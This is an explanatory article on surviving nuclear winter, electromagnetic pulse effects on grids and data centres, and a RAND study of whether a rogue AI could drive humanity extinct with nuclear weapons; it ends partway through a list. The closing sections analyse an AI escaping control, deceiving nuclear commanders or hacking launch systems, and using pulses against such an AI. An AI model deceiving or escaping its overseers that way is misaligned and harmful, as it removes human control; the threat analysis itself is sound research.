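Some people could survive in a country that couldn't feed everyone, and the headlines' main mistake was to assume that nobody would. Xia and colleagues expect less than a quarter of the population to survive in most countries, but a quarter of 40 million people is still 10 million. Even in the United States, where food production would fall by about 99 per cent, the remaining food would feed perhaps 4 or 5 million people.

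### Why the two countries do best

Australia and New Zealand are far from the cities that would burn, and the smoke over the southern hemisphere would be thinner. The ocean would also slow the cooling. New Zealand is so narrow that the sea moderates its climate almost everywhere, and much of Australia is hot enough that some crops would benefit from cooler weather. In Xia's simulations, Australian wheat yields rise or fall only slightly, but that result depends on a single crop model and may not hold.

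Australia could lose nearly 80 per cent of its wheat harvest and still grow enough to meet its people's energy needs. It usually harvests about 30 million tonnes a year, and its 28 million people would need 6.3 million tonnes, at 225 kilograms each. New Zealand exports enough food to supply its population almost four times over, according to a 2023 study by the public health researcher Nick Wilson and colleagues. If production fell by 61 per cent, as Wilson's team assumed for the 150 Tg soot case, what remained of those exports would still cover about one and a half times what New Zealanders eat.

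In a 2022 study, Matt Boyd and Wilson compared 38 island countries as possible refuges. They reduced the food energy each country produces per person by the percentages in Xia's simulations, and ruled out countries that fell below 2,200 kilocalories a day. They also scored the islands on 13 factors, such as energy supply and manufacturing. According to The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023), the countries best able to feed themselves were Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu, which together have about 35 million people. Boyd and Wilson also expected "pockets of survivors around the planet" even in the most severe case.

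The ranking favours Australia, which has factories and a large energy surplus, because it is based on which societies could stay complex enough to help restart civilisation. Preventing extinction requires much less. Many people in Solomon Islands and Vanuatu already grow most of their own food with hand tools, so losing imported fuel would affect them less than Australians, but the cold might badly damage their tropical root crops.

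### Fuel, medicines, refugees and targets

New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports all its petrol and diesel. Australia has two refineries left but imports most of its fuel. Both countries also depend on imported medicines, electronics and spare parts. People who need insulin or dialysis would die when supplies ran out, and the electricity grids would become harder to repair each year.

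Farming itself uses little of the fuel. Feeding New Zealand's 5.3 million people on wheat alone would take about 1.2 million tonnes a year. With yields 61 per cent lower than usual, that would require about 340,000 hectares and, at 100 litres a hectare, 34 million litres of diesel, or about 1 per cent of what the country burns in a normal year. Its fuel companies must hold 21 days' worth of diesel, which could in principle run the tractors for several years if nobody used it for anything else and it didn't spoil. But someone would have to ration it from the first week, and Boyd said in 2023 that he knew of no New Zealand plan for this kind of catastrophe.

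New Zealand would also have to change what it grows. Its exports are mostly milk, meat and other animal products, which depend on grass. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* calculated the smallest area of frost-resistant crops that would meet the population's energy and protein needs if all trade ended. Wheat and carrots were the most efficient pair. But New Zealand's current production of frost-resistant crops would fall 71 per cent short of those needs in a severe nuclear winter. Farmers would have to plough up pasture, find seed and machinery, and keep as many animals as the remaining grass allowed.

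Refugees would add to the demand for food. Xia and colleagues expect people from Asia to head for both countries. Indonesia alone has ten times Australia's population, and parts of it are only a few hundred kilometres away by sea. Boyd and Wilson, quoted in LADbible's *Australia and New Zealand are officially the best spots*, thought Australia could feed "many tens of millions of extra people", but that might not be enough. Few refugees could make the longer and rougher voyage to New Zealand without a large ship and fuel.

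Australia might also be attacked. LADbible notes that Australia's military pact with the United States and Britain makes the country a more likely target, whereas New Zealand is nuclear-free. An enemy might strike the joint intelligence base at Pine Gap, in the central desert, or the naval base near Perth that American and British submarines are due to use. Strikes on the largest cities could kill most Australians, since about two-thirds live in state and territory capitals. These strikes would miss most of the wheat belt, but farmers there would lose the ports, workshops and fuel depots they rely on.

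*No place to hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on which places could cope with various global catastrophes, including nuclear war, pandemics and huge volcanic eruptions. Australia and New Zealand did well against more of these threats than anywhere else, but no place did well against all of them. The review also concludes that both countries would still need trade and cooperation with others. That conclusion is about keeping an industrial society going, since people farmed and fished in both countries long before they had regular trade with the rest of the world. Boyd is a co-author, so the review is not a wholly independent check on his earlier ranking.

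### Food without normal harvests

The simplest response would be to grow hardier crops closer to the equator. Rice fails if it gets too cold while flowering, but potatoes, wheat and barley prefer cooler weather. Ladish reads the 2007 climate simulation as showing about 5°C of cooling at the equator. Lowlands that now average 27°C would average about 22°C, warm enough for potatoes if enough rain and light reached them. In Xia's 150 Tg case, Indian farmers would produce about a third of the country's normal food even with the crops they grow now.

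Planting material would be scarce at first. A hectare of potatoes takes about two tonnes of seed potatoes and yields perhaps ten times as much in good conditions. A country that began with enough for one per cent of its farmland would therefore need at least two harvests before it could plant all of it, and its people could eat none of the potatoes from those harvests.

Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, asks whether the United States could feed itself if every crop died at once and nobody could plant more. The answer depends first on stored food. If people ate 2,100 kilocalories a day, wasted little and gave nothing to animals, stocks would last 21 to 22 months in September, just before the maize and soybean harvests, and almost 70 months in December. More fishing might add a month, and sugar made from wood another three.

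During that time the country would have to build factories that grow edible bacteria on natural gas, as companies already do to make animal feed. Feeding all Americans this way would take about 16 per cent of the country's annual gas production, 6 per cent of its electricity and $530 billion worth of factories. Growing crops indoors under lamps would take nearly seven times as much electricity as the United States generates. Richards thinks the bacteria factories could probably be ready in time but sees "little room for error" after a September disaster. Current bacterial food lacks some nutrients, so people would need other foods or supplements.

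These results assume that American industry is undamaged and nobody has died, and neither would be true after a nuclear war. But few disasters would destroy every crop, and the stocks would last longer with fewer people to feed. Gas-producing countries outside the war, such as Qatar, Argentina or Nigeria, might be better able than the United States to build the factories, provided they could get the equipment. Richards chose the United States partly because it has unusually large food stocks and a broad range of industry, so the calculation does not show that smaller countries could do the same.

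*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* found that combinations of such foods could meet most nutritional needs after 150 Tg of soot, though some vitamins ran short. The paper lists damage to industry, the breakdown of trade and counterproductive government policy among its main uncertainties. These are also the main reasons to doubt that anyone would carry out such plans.

### Whether society could organise it

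The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, an October 2026 white paper by the security scholar Nick Ritchie, argues that even a limited nuclear war could set off failures far beyond the places it hit. Food, water, energy, trade and finance depend on one another, and their operators have built them to be efficient, with little in reserve. A power cut can stop water pumps and refrigerated stores, and a banking failure can stop a grain shipment even if the ship and the grain are intact. Governments would face these failures all at once, while people most needed their help.

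Researchers who study alternative foods share some of this worry. In *Where on Earth is safest from global catastrophe?*, one told Wild that the world would probably have to reorganise where it produces and trades food, and that the chance of agreeing on a good compromise after the event "seems slim". Countries have banned food exports during much smaller shortages. Farmers who feared theft might hide or eat their seed grain.

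So it would be optimistic to count on bacteria factories or a fair system of world rationing. But a failure to organise would mainly raise the death toll, and the remaining food would last longer with fewer people to eat it. The world holds roughly 900 million tonnes of grain between harvests. If looting, fire and rot destroyed 99 per cent of it, the other 9 million tonnes could feed 4 million people for ten years, about as long as the worst of the cold would last. Ladish expects small groups to seize some stores and defend them, which would be a terrible way to distribute food but would keep some people alive.

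Subsistence farmers, herders and fishing communities would depend least on distant suppliers, but many of them would starve when the weather changed. For humanity to die out, though, the famine would have to kill everyone in every fishing village, every armed group with a granary and every farming district in the southern hemisphere. Ritchie's argument makes the collapse of civilisation after a nuclear war look more likely, but it gives little reason to expect all of those groups to die out.

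### How few people could rebuild a population

A very small group can die out through inbreeding or bad luck even when it has enough food. In a population with N breeding adults, the share of genetic diversity left after t generations is roughly

H = (1 − 1/(2N))^t

A group with 50 breeding adults would keep about 90 per cent of its genetic diversity after ten generations, or some 250 years, and one with 500 would keep 99 per cent. Conservation biologists have long used 50 as a rough minimum for avoiding severe inbreeding in the short term and 500 for staying healthy in the long term. The total population has to be several times larger, because it includes children, old people and adults without children.

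Some populations have grown from fewer founders. Nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn Island in 1790 with six Polynesian men, twelve women and a baby. Ten years later all but one of the men were dead, most of them murdered, but by 1856 the island had nearly 200 inhabitants. Genetic studies suggest that the first Māori settlers of New Zealand included between 50 and 200 women. Both groups started in good health on fertile land with a mild climate, so a starving group in a nuclear winter would need more people to have the same chance of survival.

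Even Xia's worst case leaves over a billion people, spread across many countries, so most groups of survivors could fail without causing extinction.

Survivors could still die out later. Damage to the ozone layer would be worst in the far south. In simulations reported by Xu and colleagues, the summer UV index there passes 45 between six and nine years after the war. Values in southern Australia and New Zealand would be lower but still dangerous. Epidemics would spread easily among hungry people. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a study which found that epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas. The survivors also faced war and forced labour, yet they still have millions of descendants.

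If industry never recovered, people would have to live as their ancestors did. A study cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins suggests, based on how long the human genus has survived, that the natural risk of extinction is less than 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, the risk over a thousand years without industry would be about 0.1 per cent. It could be higher for people who had lost their ancestors' skills and lived in a damaged environment. They would also be unable to deflect an asteroid or make a vaccine. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider direct extinction unlikely, and their main concern about nuclear war is this weaker defence against other disasters.

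### Estimates of the chance of extinction

Some estimates give the chance of extinction if a nuclear war happens, while others give the chance of extinction from nuclear war over a period, such as the rest of this century. The second kind should be lower, because the war may never happen:

P(extinction by 2100) = P(war by 2100) × P(extinction, given war)

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman asked the climate scientist Luke Oman, a co-author of the 2007 nuclear winter study, how likely it was that the study's 150 Tg case would kill everyone. Oman put the chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, one of the lowest such estimates. He expected survivors to live mainly by fishing and by farming with little fuel or fertiliser, especially in places like New Zealand. He assumed that 1,000 to 5,000 people would be enough for recovery.

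Oman's main evidence was that humans had survived the eruption of Toba, a giant volcano in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. He thought it might have cooled the world about as much as a nuclear winter, and perhaps reduced humanity to a small population. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins say newer evidence makes it unlikely that Toba nearly wiped out humans. That could mean people coped well with severe cold, or that the cold was milder than Oman assumed, which would make their survival weaker evidence. Oman gave a 1 to 5 per cent chance that the southern hemisphere would fare worse than it did after Toba. His estimate implies that even if it did, the chance of extinction would be at most 1 per cent. He had never made such an estimate before and said he could be wrong.

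Ladish puts the chance of human extinction at less than 1 per cent if the major powers fight with their full arsenals. He expects some people to survive even the coldest simulated winter, thinks the simulations probably exaggerate the cooling, and argues that military planners can avoid burning cities because they know about the danger. The last argument is the weakest because war plans are secret and Ladish, who has spoken to American officials, acknowledges that American plans target cities in some circumstances.

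The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that nuclear war has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He counts permanent collapse as an existential catastrophe as well as extinction, so his figure for extinction alone would be lower. Ord found it hard to see why New Zealand or south-eastern Australia would not survive with most of their technology and institutions intact. His estimate allows for errors in the science and for larger arsenals in future.

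Shulman's estimate is lower. In the discussion of Ladish's essay, he put the chance that nuclear weapons alone would directly cause extinction by 2100 "enough below 0.1%" that he judges work on nuclear risk mainly by the deaths and disruption it could prevent. The expected harm is still large enough to matter. A commenter on *Nuclear weapons problem profile* estimated that deaths from nuclear winter, averaged over time, come to about 7 per million people a year, or roughly 60,000 a year at today's population. A commenter replying to *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* also calls Ord's estimates too high, but warns that an all-out war would make the use of biological weapons much more likely. Shulman likewise thinks nuclear weapons could contribute to extinction in a war that also involved biological weapons and AI.

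In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a prediction tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55 per cent among the experts and 0.074 per cent among the superforecasters. Ten participants put it at exactly zero. The median estimate for a nuclear war killing more than a tenth of humanity was 8 per cent among the experts and 4 per cent among the superforecasters. Dividing each group's first median by its second suggests a chance of extinction given such a war of about 7 per cent for the experts and 2 per cent for the superforecasters, although a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what anyone believed.

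| Estimate | Chance of extinction | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Oman, 2012 | 0.001–0.01% | Given a war that produces 150 Tg of soot |
| Ladish | Under 1% | Given a full-scale war |
| Future of Humanity Institute poll, 2008 | 1% | Before 2100 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 0.55% | By 2100 |
| Ord, 2020 | 0.1%, including permanent collapse | Over 100 years |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.074% | By 2100 |
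| Shulman | Well below 0.1% | By 2100, from nuclear weapons alone |

If the chance of a full-scale war by 2100 were 10 per cent, Ladish's limit would put the risk below 0.1 per cent, close to Ord's estimate. Oman's range would put it between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, even if every such war produced 150 Tg of soot. Figures as small as Oman's are hard to trust, because the chance of a serious mistake in the analysis is much larger. The experts' implied 7 per cent seems too high for today's arsenals, since nobody has described in detail how a nuclear winter would kill the last groups of survivors.

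In newer forecasts, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that a nuclear conflict would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. Most such wars would be far smaller than the one in Xia's worst case.

Larger arsenals could make all these estimates out of date. Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, agrees that today's weapons are very unlikely to kill everyone, but points out that the world could afford many more. He puts the full cost of a warhead on a land-based missile at $50–100 million. At that price, the United States' annual military spending at the time, $700 billion, would have bought 7,000 to 14,000 of them. Soot would not increase in proportion to the number of warheads, because there are a limited number of cities to burn.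 Oman thought a larger attack would be most dangerous if it set more fires in the southern hemisphere, where he expected most of the survivors to be.

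## Starfish Prime, 1962, and what an electromagnetic pulse does to computers

A nuclear weapon that explodes above the atmosphere can send an electromagnetic pulse across a continent. The pulse does not hurt people directly, so it could kill them only by breaking things they depend on. In 1962 an American test in space put out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, and a Soviet one damaged telephone and power lines in Kazakhstan. Modern electronics are more delicate, but it is uncertain whether a pulse would ruin the computers in a data centre. The pulse would be more likely to stop them by cutting off their electricity.

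### The streetlights of Honolulu

The United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific, near Johnston Atoll, at about 11 pm Hawaiian time on 8 July 1962. The flash from this test, called Starfish Prime, lit up the night sky in Honolulu, 1,445 kilometres away.

Popular accounts exaggerate the damage. Smithsonian Magazine's *Going Nuclear Over the Pacific* claims that the pulse "knocked out electrical service in Hawaii". *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?* (Vittitoe, 1989), a study for the Sandia weapons laboratory, found that about 30 strings of streetlights had failed, or 1 per cent of the lights. The power company's distribution equipment was not damaged. An engineer watching from a hillside near Pearl Harbor did not notice any streetlights go out.

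Burglar alarms and air-raid sirens also went off, a microwave telephone link failed, and the pulse damaged a radio transmitter that scientists were using in an experiment. *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), a report on the American power grid by the consulting firm Metatech, lists these incidents. *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret Nuclear Test* (Boatman, 2022) reports that the island of Kauai lost contact with the other islands.

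The streetlight bulbs survived, but a safety device failed on each affected string. The device consisted of two small lead discs with a thin plastic washer between them. If a wire in the string broke, the voltage would rise until a spark jumped between the discs, which let the current bypass the break. Vittitoe estimated that the pulse put about 950 volts across the discs on one street, short of the 1,000 to 1,200 needed for a spark. But the string already carried up to 750 volts, so the combined voltage could pass the limit if both peaked at the same moment and the wires lay at a suitable angle to the pulse. The need for both conditions would explain why most strings survived.

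Once the spark formed, the ordinary electricity supply did most of the damage by melting the lead, which short-circuited the string. A repairman could fix each string in about five minutes.

The pulse that reached Honolulu was much weaker than a nuclear weapon can produce. Vittitoe cites a calculated peak of 5,600 volts per metre there, about a ninth of the 50,000 that engineers use as a benchmark today.

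The explosion also damaged satellites, but through a different mechanism. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the bomb's fission products, forming a new radiation belt around the planet. Over the following months, the electrons ruined solar panels and circuits, and at least half a dozen satellites failed, including Ariel 1, Britain's first. Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the explosion, also stopped working early, according to *Starfish Prime*, an entry on a space history site.

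### The Soviet test over Kazakhstan

On 22 October 1962 the Soviet Union exploded a 300-kiloton warhead about 290 kilometres above Kazakhstan. It had roughly a fifth of Starfish Prime's yield, but long telephone and power lines ran below it.

The Russian scientist Vladimir Loborev described the damage from that year's Soviet high-altitude tests at a conference in 1994. According to a summary by Savage and colleagues, a long overhead communication line failed, and so did a buried one more than 600 kilometres from the point beneath the explosion. Broken insulators caused short circuits on power lines, and some lines fell to the ground. Diesel generators also failed.

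Much of the electrical equipment in use in 1962 relied on vacuum tubes and heavy mechanical switches, which withstand voltage surges far better than microchips do. The tests show that a pulse can disable long lines, but they are a poor guide to what it would do to a modern computer.

### How the pulse forms

About a thousandth of the bomb's energy leaves as gamma rays, which start the pulse. Those heading towards the Earth travel unhindered through space until they reach air thick enough to stop them, roughly 40 to 20 kilometres up. There they knock electrons out of air molecules, sending the electrons forward at nearly the speed of light.

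The Earth's magnetic field then bends the paths of all these electrons in the same direction. Moving electrons are an electric current, and a sudden current gives off radio waves, as in a transmitter's aerial. The waves travel downward at the same speed as the gamma rays, so waves from each layer of air add to those from the layers above, and the pulse grows stronger over tens of kilometres. The pulse rises to its peak within a few billionths of a second.

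The physicist Hans Bethe estimated the pulse in 1957, but he assumed that the electrons flew straight, so his answer was far too low. During the 1962 tests, the pulse was too strong for some measuring instruments to record. Physicists worked out the correct explanation over the next three years.

A bigger bomb does not produce a proportionally stronger pulse, because the radiation also makes the air conduct electricity, which weakens the field. The peak levels off at around 50,000 volts per metre. Savage and colleagues warn that yield is a poor guide to the pulse's strength, because much depends on the weapon's design.

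What follows this first burst is weaker but lasts longer. Engineers divide the pulse into three parts.

| Part | Cause | Peak field (volts per metre) | Duration | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Electrons knocked loose by the first gamma rays | 50,000 | About a millionth of a second | Electronics, insulators, small transformers |
| E2 | Scattered gamma rays and neutrons | 100 | Up to about a second | Similar to nearby lightning |
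| E3 | The explosion and its hot debris disturb the Earth's magnetic field | 0.02–0.04 | Seconds to minutes | Power grids, large transformers |

The peak for E2 comes from *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019). Horton expects E2 to have no effect on transmission grids. *Comparing the Impact of HEMP Electric Field Waveforms on a Synthetic Grid* (Lee and Overbye, 2018) gives two E3 peaks that engineers have used to test grids, 24 and 40 volts per kilometre.

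E3 is much weaker, but its voltage adds up along a power line. At 40 volts per kilometre, a 100-kilometre line would have 4,000 volts between its ends. The line, the transformers and the ground form a loop with a resistance of only a few ohms, so hundreds of amperes could flow.

Transformers are built for current that reverses many times a second, and a nearly steady current magnetises their iron cores too strongly in one direction. The transformers then overheat and put an extra load on the grid, which may collapse. Solar storms have the same effect, and one blacked out Quebec for about nine hours in March 1989.

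The E1 surge in a line, by contrast, grows little once the line is longer than about a kilometre. High-voltage transmission lines can withstand it fairly well, but the electronics that control them may not.

### Why the pulse does not hurt people

The power of a radio wave passing through each square metre is

S = E²/377

where E is the electric field in volts per metre and 377 ohms is a constant for radio waves in air or empty space. At 50,000 volts per metre this comes to 6.6 million watts per square metre, which sounds deadly. But E1 stays near that strength for only about 20 billionths of a second, so it delivers about 0.13 joules per square metre. A resting person gives off that much body heat in little more than a thousandth of a second.

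Unlike gamma rays, radio waves also lack the energy to break DNA. The air stops the bomb's gamma rays and X-rays long before they reach the ground, and no blast reaches the ground either. The flash could injure the eyes of anyone looking straight at it, and people who rely on electronic medical equipment could die if it failed. Nearly everyone else under the explosion would be physically unharmed.

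### Why most nuclear explosions have only a local pulse

E1 can reach every place from which the explosion is above the horizon. For a burst 400 kilometres up, this area is a circle about 2,200 kilometres in radius, enough to cover nearly all of the contiguous United States. For a burst at 75 kilometres, the radius is about 970 kilometres.

Explosions over cities and missile silos happen much lower, where the air is thick. The air soon absorbs the gamma rays, and the electrons stop within metres, before the magnetic field can bend their paths much. Savage and colleagues suggest that E1 can usually be ignored for bursts below about 20 kilometres. A burst on or near the ground creates strong fields close by, but they matter mainly to buried military equipment, since the blast would wreck most other things in the area.

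A nuclear war fought only with low airbursts and ground bursts would therefore not produce a continental pulse. To produce one, somebody would have to choose to explode a warhead at high altitude. That is still quite likely in a large war, because it would take only one warhead and might disrupt the enemy's communications at the start.

### What tests say about the power grid

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electric utilities support, spent three years studying how an electromagnetic pulse would affect the American transmission system. Its announcement of the results (EPRI, 2019) describes extensive laboratory tests and computer analysis using scenarios from Los Alamos. The American Public Power Association reports that the testing took place in Charlotte and Knoxville.

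EPRI concluded that a pulse could damage a significant amount of the grid's electronics and cause the voltage to collapse across a region. According to Power Magazine, it did not find support for the common warning that one burst could black out the whole country for months or years.

The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report on High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse* (2019) warns American policymakers against relying on EPRI's methods and conclusions. The task force believes that relying on them would leave the grid without effective protection.

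Radasky's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse* (2014) is also more pessimistic than EPRI. He thinks a burst over any continent could shut down the exposed grids, which would in turn disrupt water, food, transport and communications. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, because utilities would have to pay for much of the protection and Radasky's firm, Metatech, specialises in studying the threat.

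Lightning arresters are a simple way to protect the small transformers that supply homes. In tests described by Savage and colleagues, transformers of this kind failed at pulses of a little under 300,000 volts without arresters. With arresters fitted, they survived pulses of up to 1 million volts, the most the testing machine could produce. The arresters may work less well on real poles, where installers often connect them with long wires.

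On this evidence a regional blackout seems more likely than a national one lasting years, but nobody can be confident of that. E3 might destroy large transformers, which could take years to replace. Horton, an EPRI researcher, said in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that a pulse "would hit everything", but EPRI had studied only transmission, not power stations or the equipment that uses the electricity.

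A year-long blackout could kill a great many people in a rich country, where taps, hospitals and food distribution all need electricity, but a pulse alone could not kill everyone. Roughly 700 million people have no electricity at home today, and those who also grow their own food would lose little. Even bursts over every continent would leave farmland, animals and hand tools intact, and would not cause the cold and darkness of a nuclear winter. After a nuclear war, though, a pulse could worsen the famine by stopping tractors, pumps and radios.

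### What the pulse would do inside a data centre

The largest data centres now hold the computers that train and run AI systems, so an AI that set off nuclear weapons might damage its own hardware. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks whether the United States could use high-altitude bursts as a last resort against an AI that had escaped human control and spread around the world.

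One reason to expect damage is that even a short piece of metal can pick up a high voltage. In a field of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor 1 centimetre long could pick up 500 volts, and one 10 centimetres long 5,000. Many computer chips run on about 1 volt, and Vermeer notes that 500 volts could permanently damage small components.

Buildings weaken the field, though. Vermeer cites guidance that a windowless building with metal siding reduces it tenfold, while brick and concrete give less protection. The table applies that tenfold reduction to the strongest field and to an average one. In Savage and colleagues' example of a burst 75 kilometres up, the average field over the exposed area was about a tenth of the maximum. The last row assumes a room built to the American military standard, which requires roughly a 10,000-fold reduction at most of the important frequencies.

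| Location | Field (volts per metre) | Across 1 cm (volts) | Across 10 cm (volts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, strongest field | 50,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Metal-sided building, strongest field | 5,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Metal-sided building, average field | 500 | 5 | 50 |
| Military-standard room, strongest field | 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

These voltages are for a conductor lined up with the field. Most would be lower inside a server, where the metal case and rack provide further shielding. Manufacturers also protect many components against static electricity, because a person who has walked across a carpet can carry several thousand volts. Vermeer expects this protection to help, though by an amount that varies widely and is hard to predict.

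Cables are a bigger worry than the chips' own wiring. Power cables run into the building from outside, and copper wires connect many of the sensors and controls for pumps and fans. These cables can collect far more energy than a conductor inside a server and carry it past the walls. The optical fibres that carry most data in and out are less of a problem because they don't conduct electricity. If the pulse knocked out the cooling controls, the servers would overheat or shut themselves down within minutes, even if every chip survived.

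Equipment that is switched on is also more vulnerable. A pulse too weak to destroy a circuit can still open a path through it for current from the machine's own power supply. That current then burns out the circuit, much as the mains current melted the lead discs in Honolulu. Often the damage would be milder, such as a crash or corrupted data that a restart could fix. Spare computers stored unplugged in a metal container would have a very good chance of surviving.

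Stored data would also survive the pulse. The pulse's magnetic field equals its electric field divided by the speed of light, or about 0.17 millitesla at the peak. That is only three to six times the Earth's own magnetic field and far too weak to wipe a hard disk or tape. A disk drive's electronics might fail, but a copy of an AI system on a disk in a cupboard would almost certainly remain readable in another drive.

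Vermeer concludes that the damage to real computing facilities is highly uncertain, and that only setting off an actual pulse could settle the question. The second claim goes too far, because engineers have built simulators that expose equipment as large as a missile to a pulse, and they could use them to test a rack of servers with its cables and cooling. EPRI studied the grid, so its results do not show how computing facilities would fare. No simulator can reproduce the effect on thousands of connected sites at once.

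### How many bursts it would take

Vermeer estimates that each burst would produce more than 75 per cent of the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million, so blanketing it would take

8,000,000 km² / 100,000 km² = 80 bursts

He gives a range of 50 to 100, based on an area he read off a map in the report by Savage and colleagues. Covering a tenth of the world's land at that strength would take about 150. The attacker would also have to wait between bursts. Each one electrically charges the upper air, which weakens the next pulse until the air recovers, and nobody knows how long that takes.

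Exploding the warheads higher would spread the pulse over more land but make it weaker, since the strongest fields generally require a burst below 100 kilometres. Far fewer bursts would be needed if half the peak field, rather than the 75 per cent assumed here, were enough to wreck a data centre.

An attacker targeting only data centres would not need to cover the whole country, because data centres tend to cluster. A circle of 100,000 square kilometres is nearly 360 kilometres across, so one well-placed burst could expose all the data centres in northern Virginia, the largest concentration in the world, to a strong field.

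Such an attack would also damage the electronics people would need to fight a rogue AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike. Vermeer considers the option highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances.

### Losing power, and protecting against it

An attack would be more likely to stop data centres by blacking out the grid. Every server needs electricity, however well the building shields it, and one regional blackout could shut down dozens of sites. Vermeer mentions blackouts but leaves them mostly for future work. A blackout would do less lasting harm to the computers, which could restart once the power returned.

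Most data centres have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators that then take over, but the generators might not start. Diesel generators failed in the Soviet tests, and modern ones have electronic controls. E3 can also distort the electricity supply in ways that disrupt backup systems, according to slides published by IEEE, an engineers' association.

Even if the generators worked, they would soon need more fuel. A data centre that uses 100 megawatts would burn about 650,000 litres of diesel a day, which would fill some 20 road tankers. Many sites store enough for one to three days. Deliveries would be hard to arrange in a blackout, when hospitals and water companies would need the same fuel. Some newer AI data centres have their own gas turbines, but the pipelines that feed them depend on electronic controls that a pulse could also disrupt.

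Owners could protect a site against the pulse itself with methods that armed forces have used for decades. They would enclose the computers in continuous metal, fit a surge protector or filter to every cable that enters, and bring air in through narrow metal tubes that block radio waves. Small mistakes, such as a gap along a seam or a badly earthed cable, can ruin the protection. Engineers often put the cost at a few per cent of the price of a new building, and much higher for an existing one. In an AI data centre the chips cost far more than the building, so the owner could probably afford the shielding. Keeping the site running through a blackout of several months would be much harder, because it would need its own power station, a secure supply of fuel, and spare parts for both the station and the data centre.

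## RAND's 2025 study and whether an AI would need nuclear weapons

An AI that tried to kill every human with only today's nuclear weapons would probably fail, for the same reasons a human attacker would. A large nuclear war would also cut the AI off from the electricity, chips and skilled people that keep it running, so an AI with long-term plans would have good reason to avoid one until machines could replace those people. But this would not restrain an AI indifferent to its own future, and leaders could still start a war because AI had misled or frightened them.

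### The RAND team's method

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Vermeer, who also wrote the RAND paper on using electromagnetic pulses against a rogue AI, described the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove that hypothesis.

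RAND's researchers examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as success. They worked out how an AI might exploit each of three dangers that people often describe as threats to human survival, including nuclear war. The study was an analysis on paper, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls it a wargame.

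The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easier to defend, because a plan with an even chance of killing everyone would not be a conclusive threat. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if the risk were high.

### Why the team ruled out nuclear weapons

The RAND team found "no plausible way" for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable. Vermeer is a little more cautious in Scientific American, writing that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would "most likely" leave some people alive.

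He gives three reasons. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. Burning the places with the most fuel would still produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. And there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

The asteroid comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a winter milder than the asteroid's might still kill everyone. The claim about farmland depends on whether pasture is included. Farms cover about 48 million square kilometres, of which about 16 million is cropland and the rest is pasture. By the more pessimistic of the two estimates in the Castle Bravo section, ground bursts of every usable warhead would put heavy fallout on about 16 million square kilometres, which in theory is just enough to cover all the cropland. By the estimate based on Bravo's own fallout, they would cover about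 a seventh of the cropland. Real plumes would overlap and drift out to sea, so Vermeer's conclusion holds, but with a smaller margin for cropland than for farmland as a whole.

His assumption that an AI could fire every warhead is very generous. Most warheads are retired or in storage, and people would have to fetch them and fit them to missiles or aircraft. An AI with no human helpers might at best launch the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert. At the average yield, those total about 450 megatons, less than a quarter of the yield of all usable warheads. The AI would also have to get into several countries' separate command systems at about the same time, before any country noticed and disconnected its weapons.

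The RAND report describes three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might deliberately give AI a part in its nuclear decisions. An AI might deceive the people who control the weapons, using propaganda about an enemy or false technical data. Or it might break into the control systems. These routes are separate, and any one of them could be enough to start a war, though The Sociable concludes that an AI would need all three.

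The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that studies and campaigns on threats to human survival, points out in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that RAND's report treats both deception and unauthorised control as serious risks. RAND's reassuring finding is about extinction and does not rule out an AI causing a war that killed billions.

### The four capabilities

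The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to kill everyone by any of the routes it studied:

- the objective of causing human extinction
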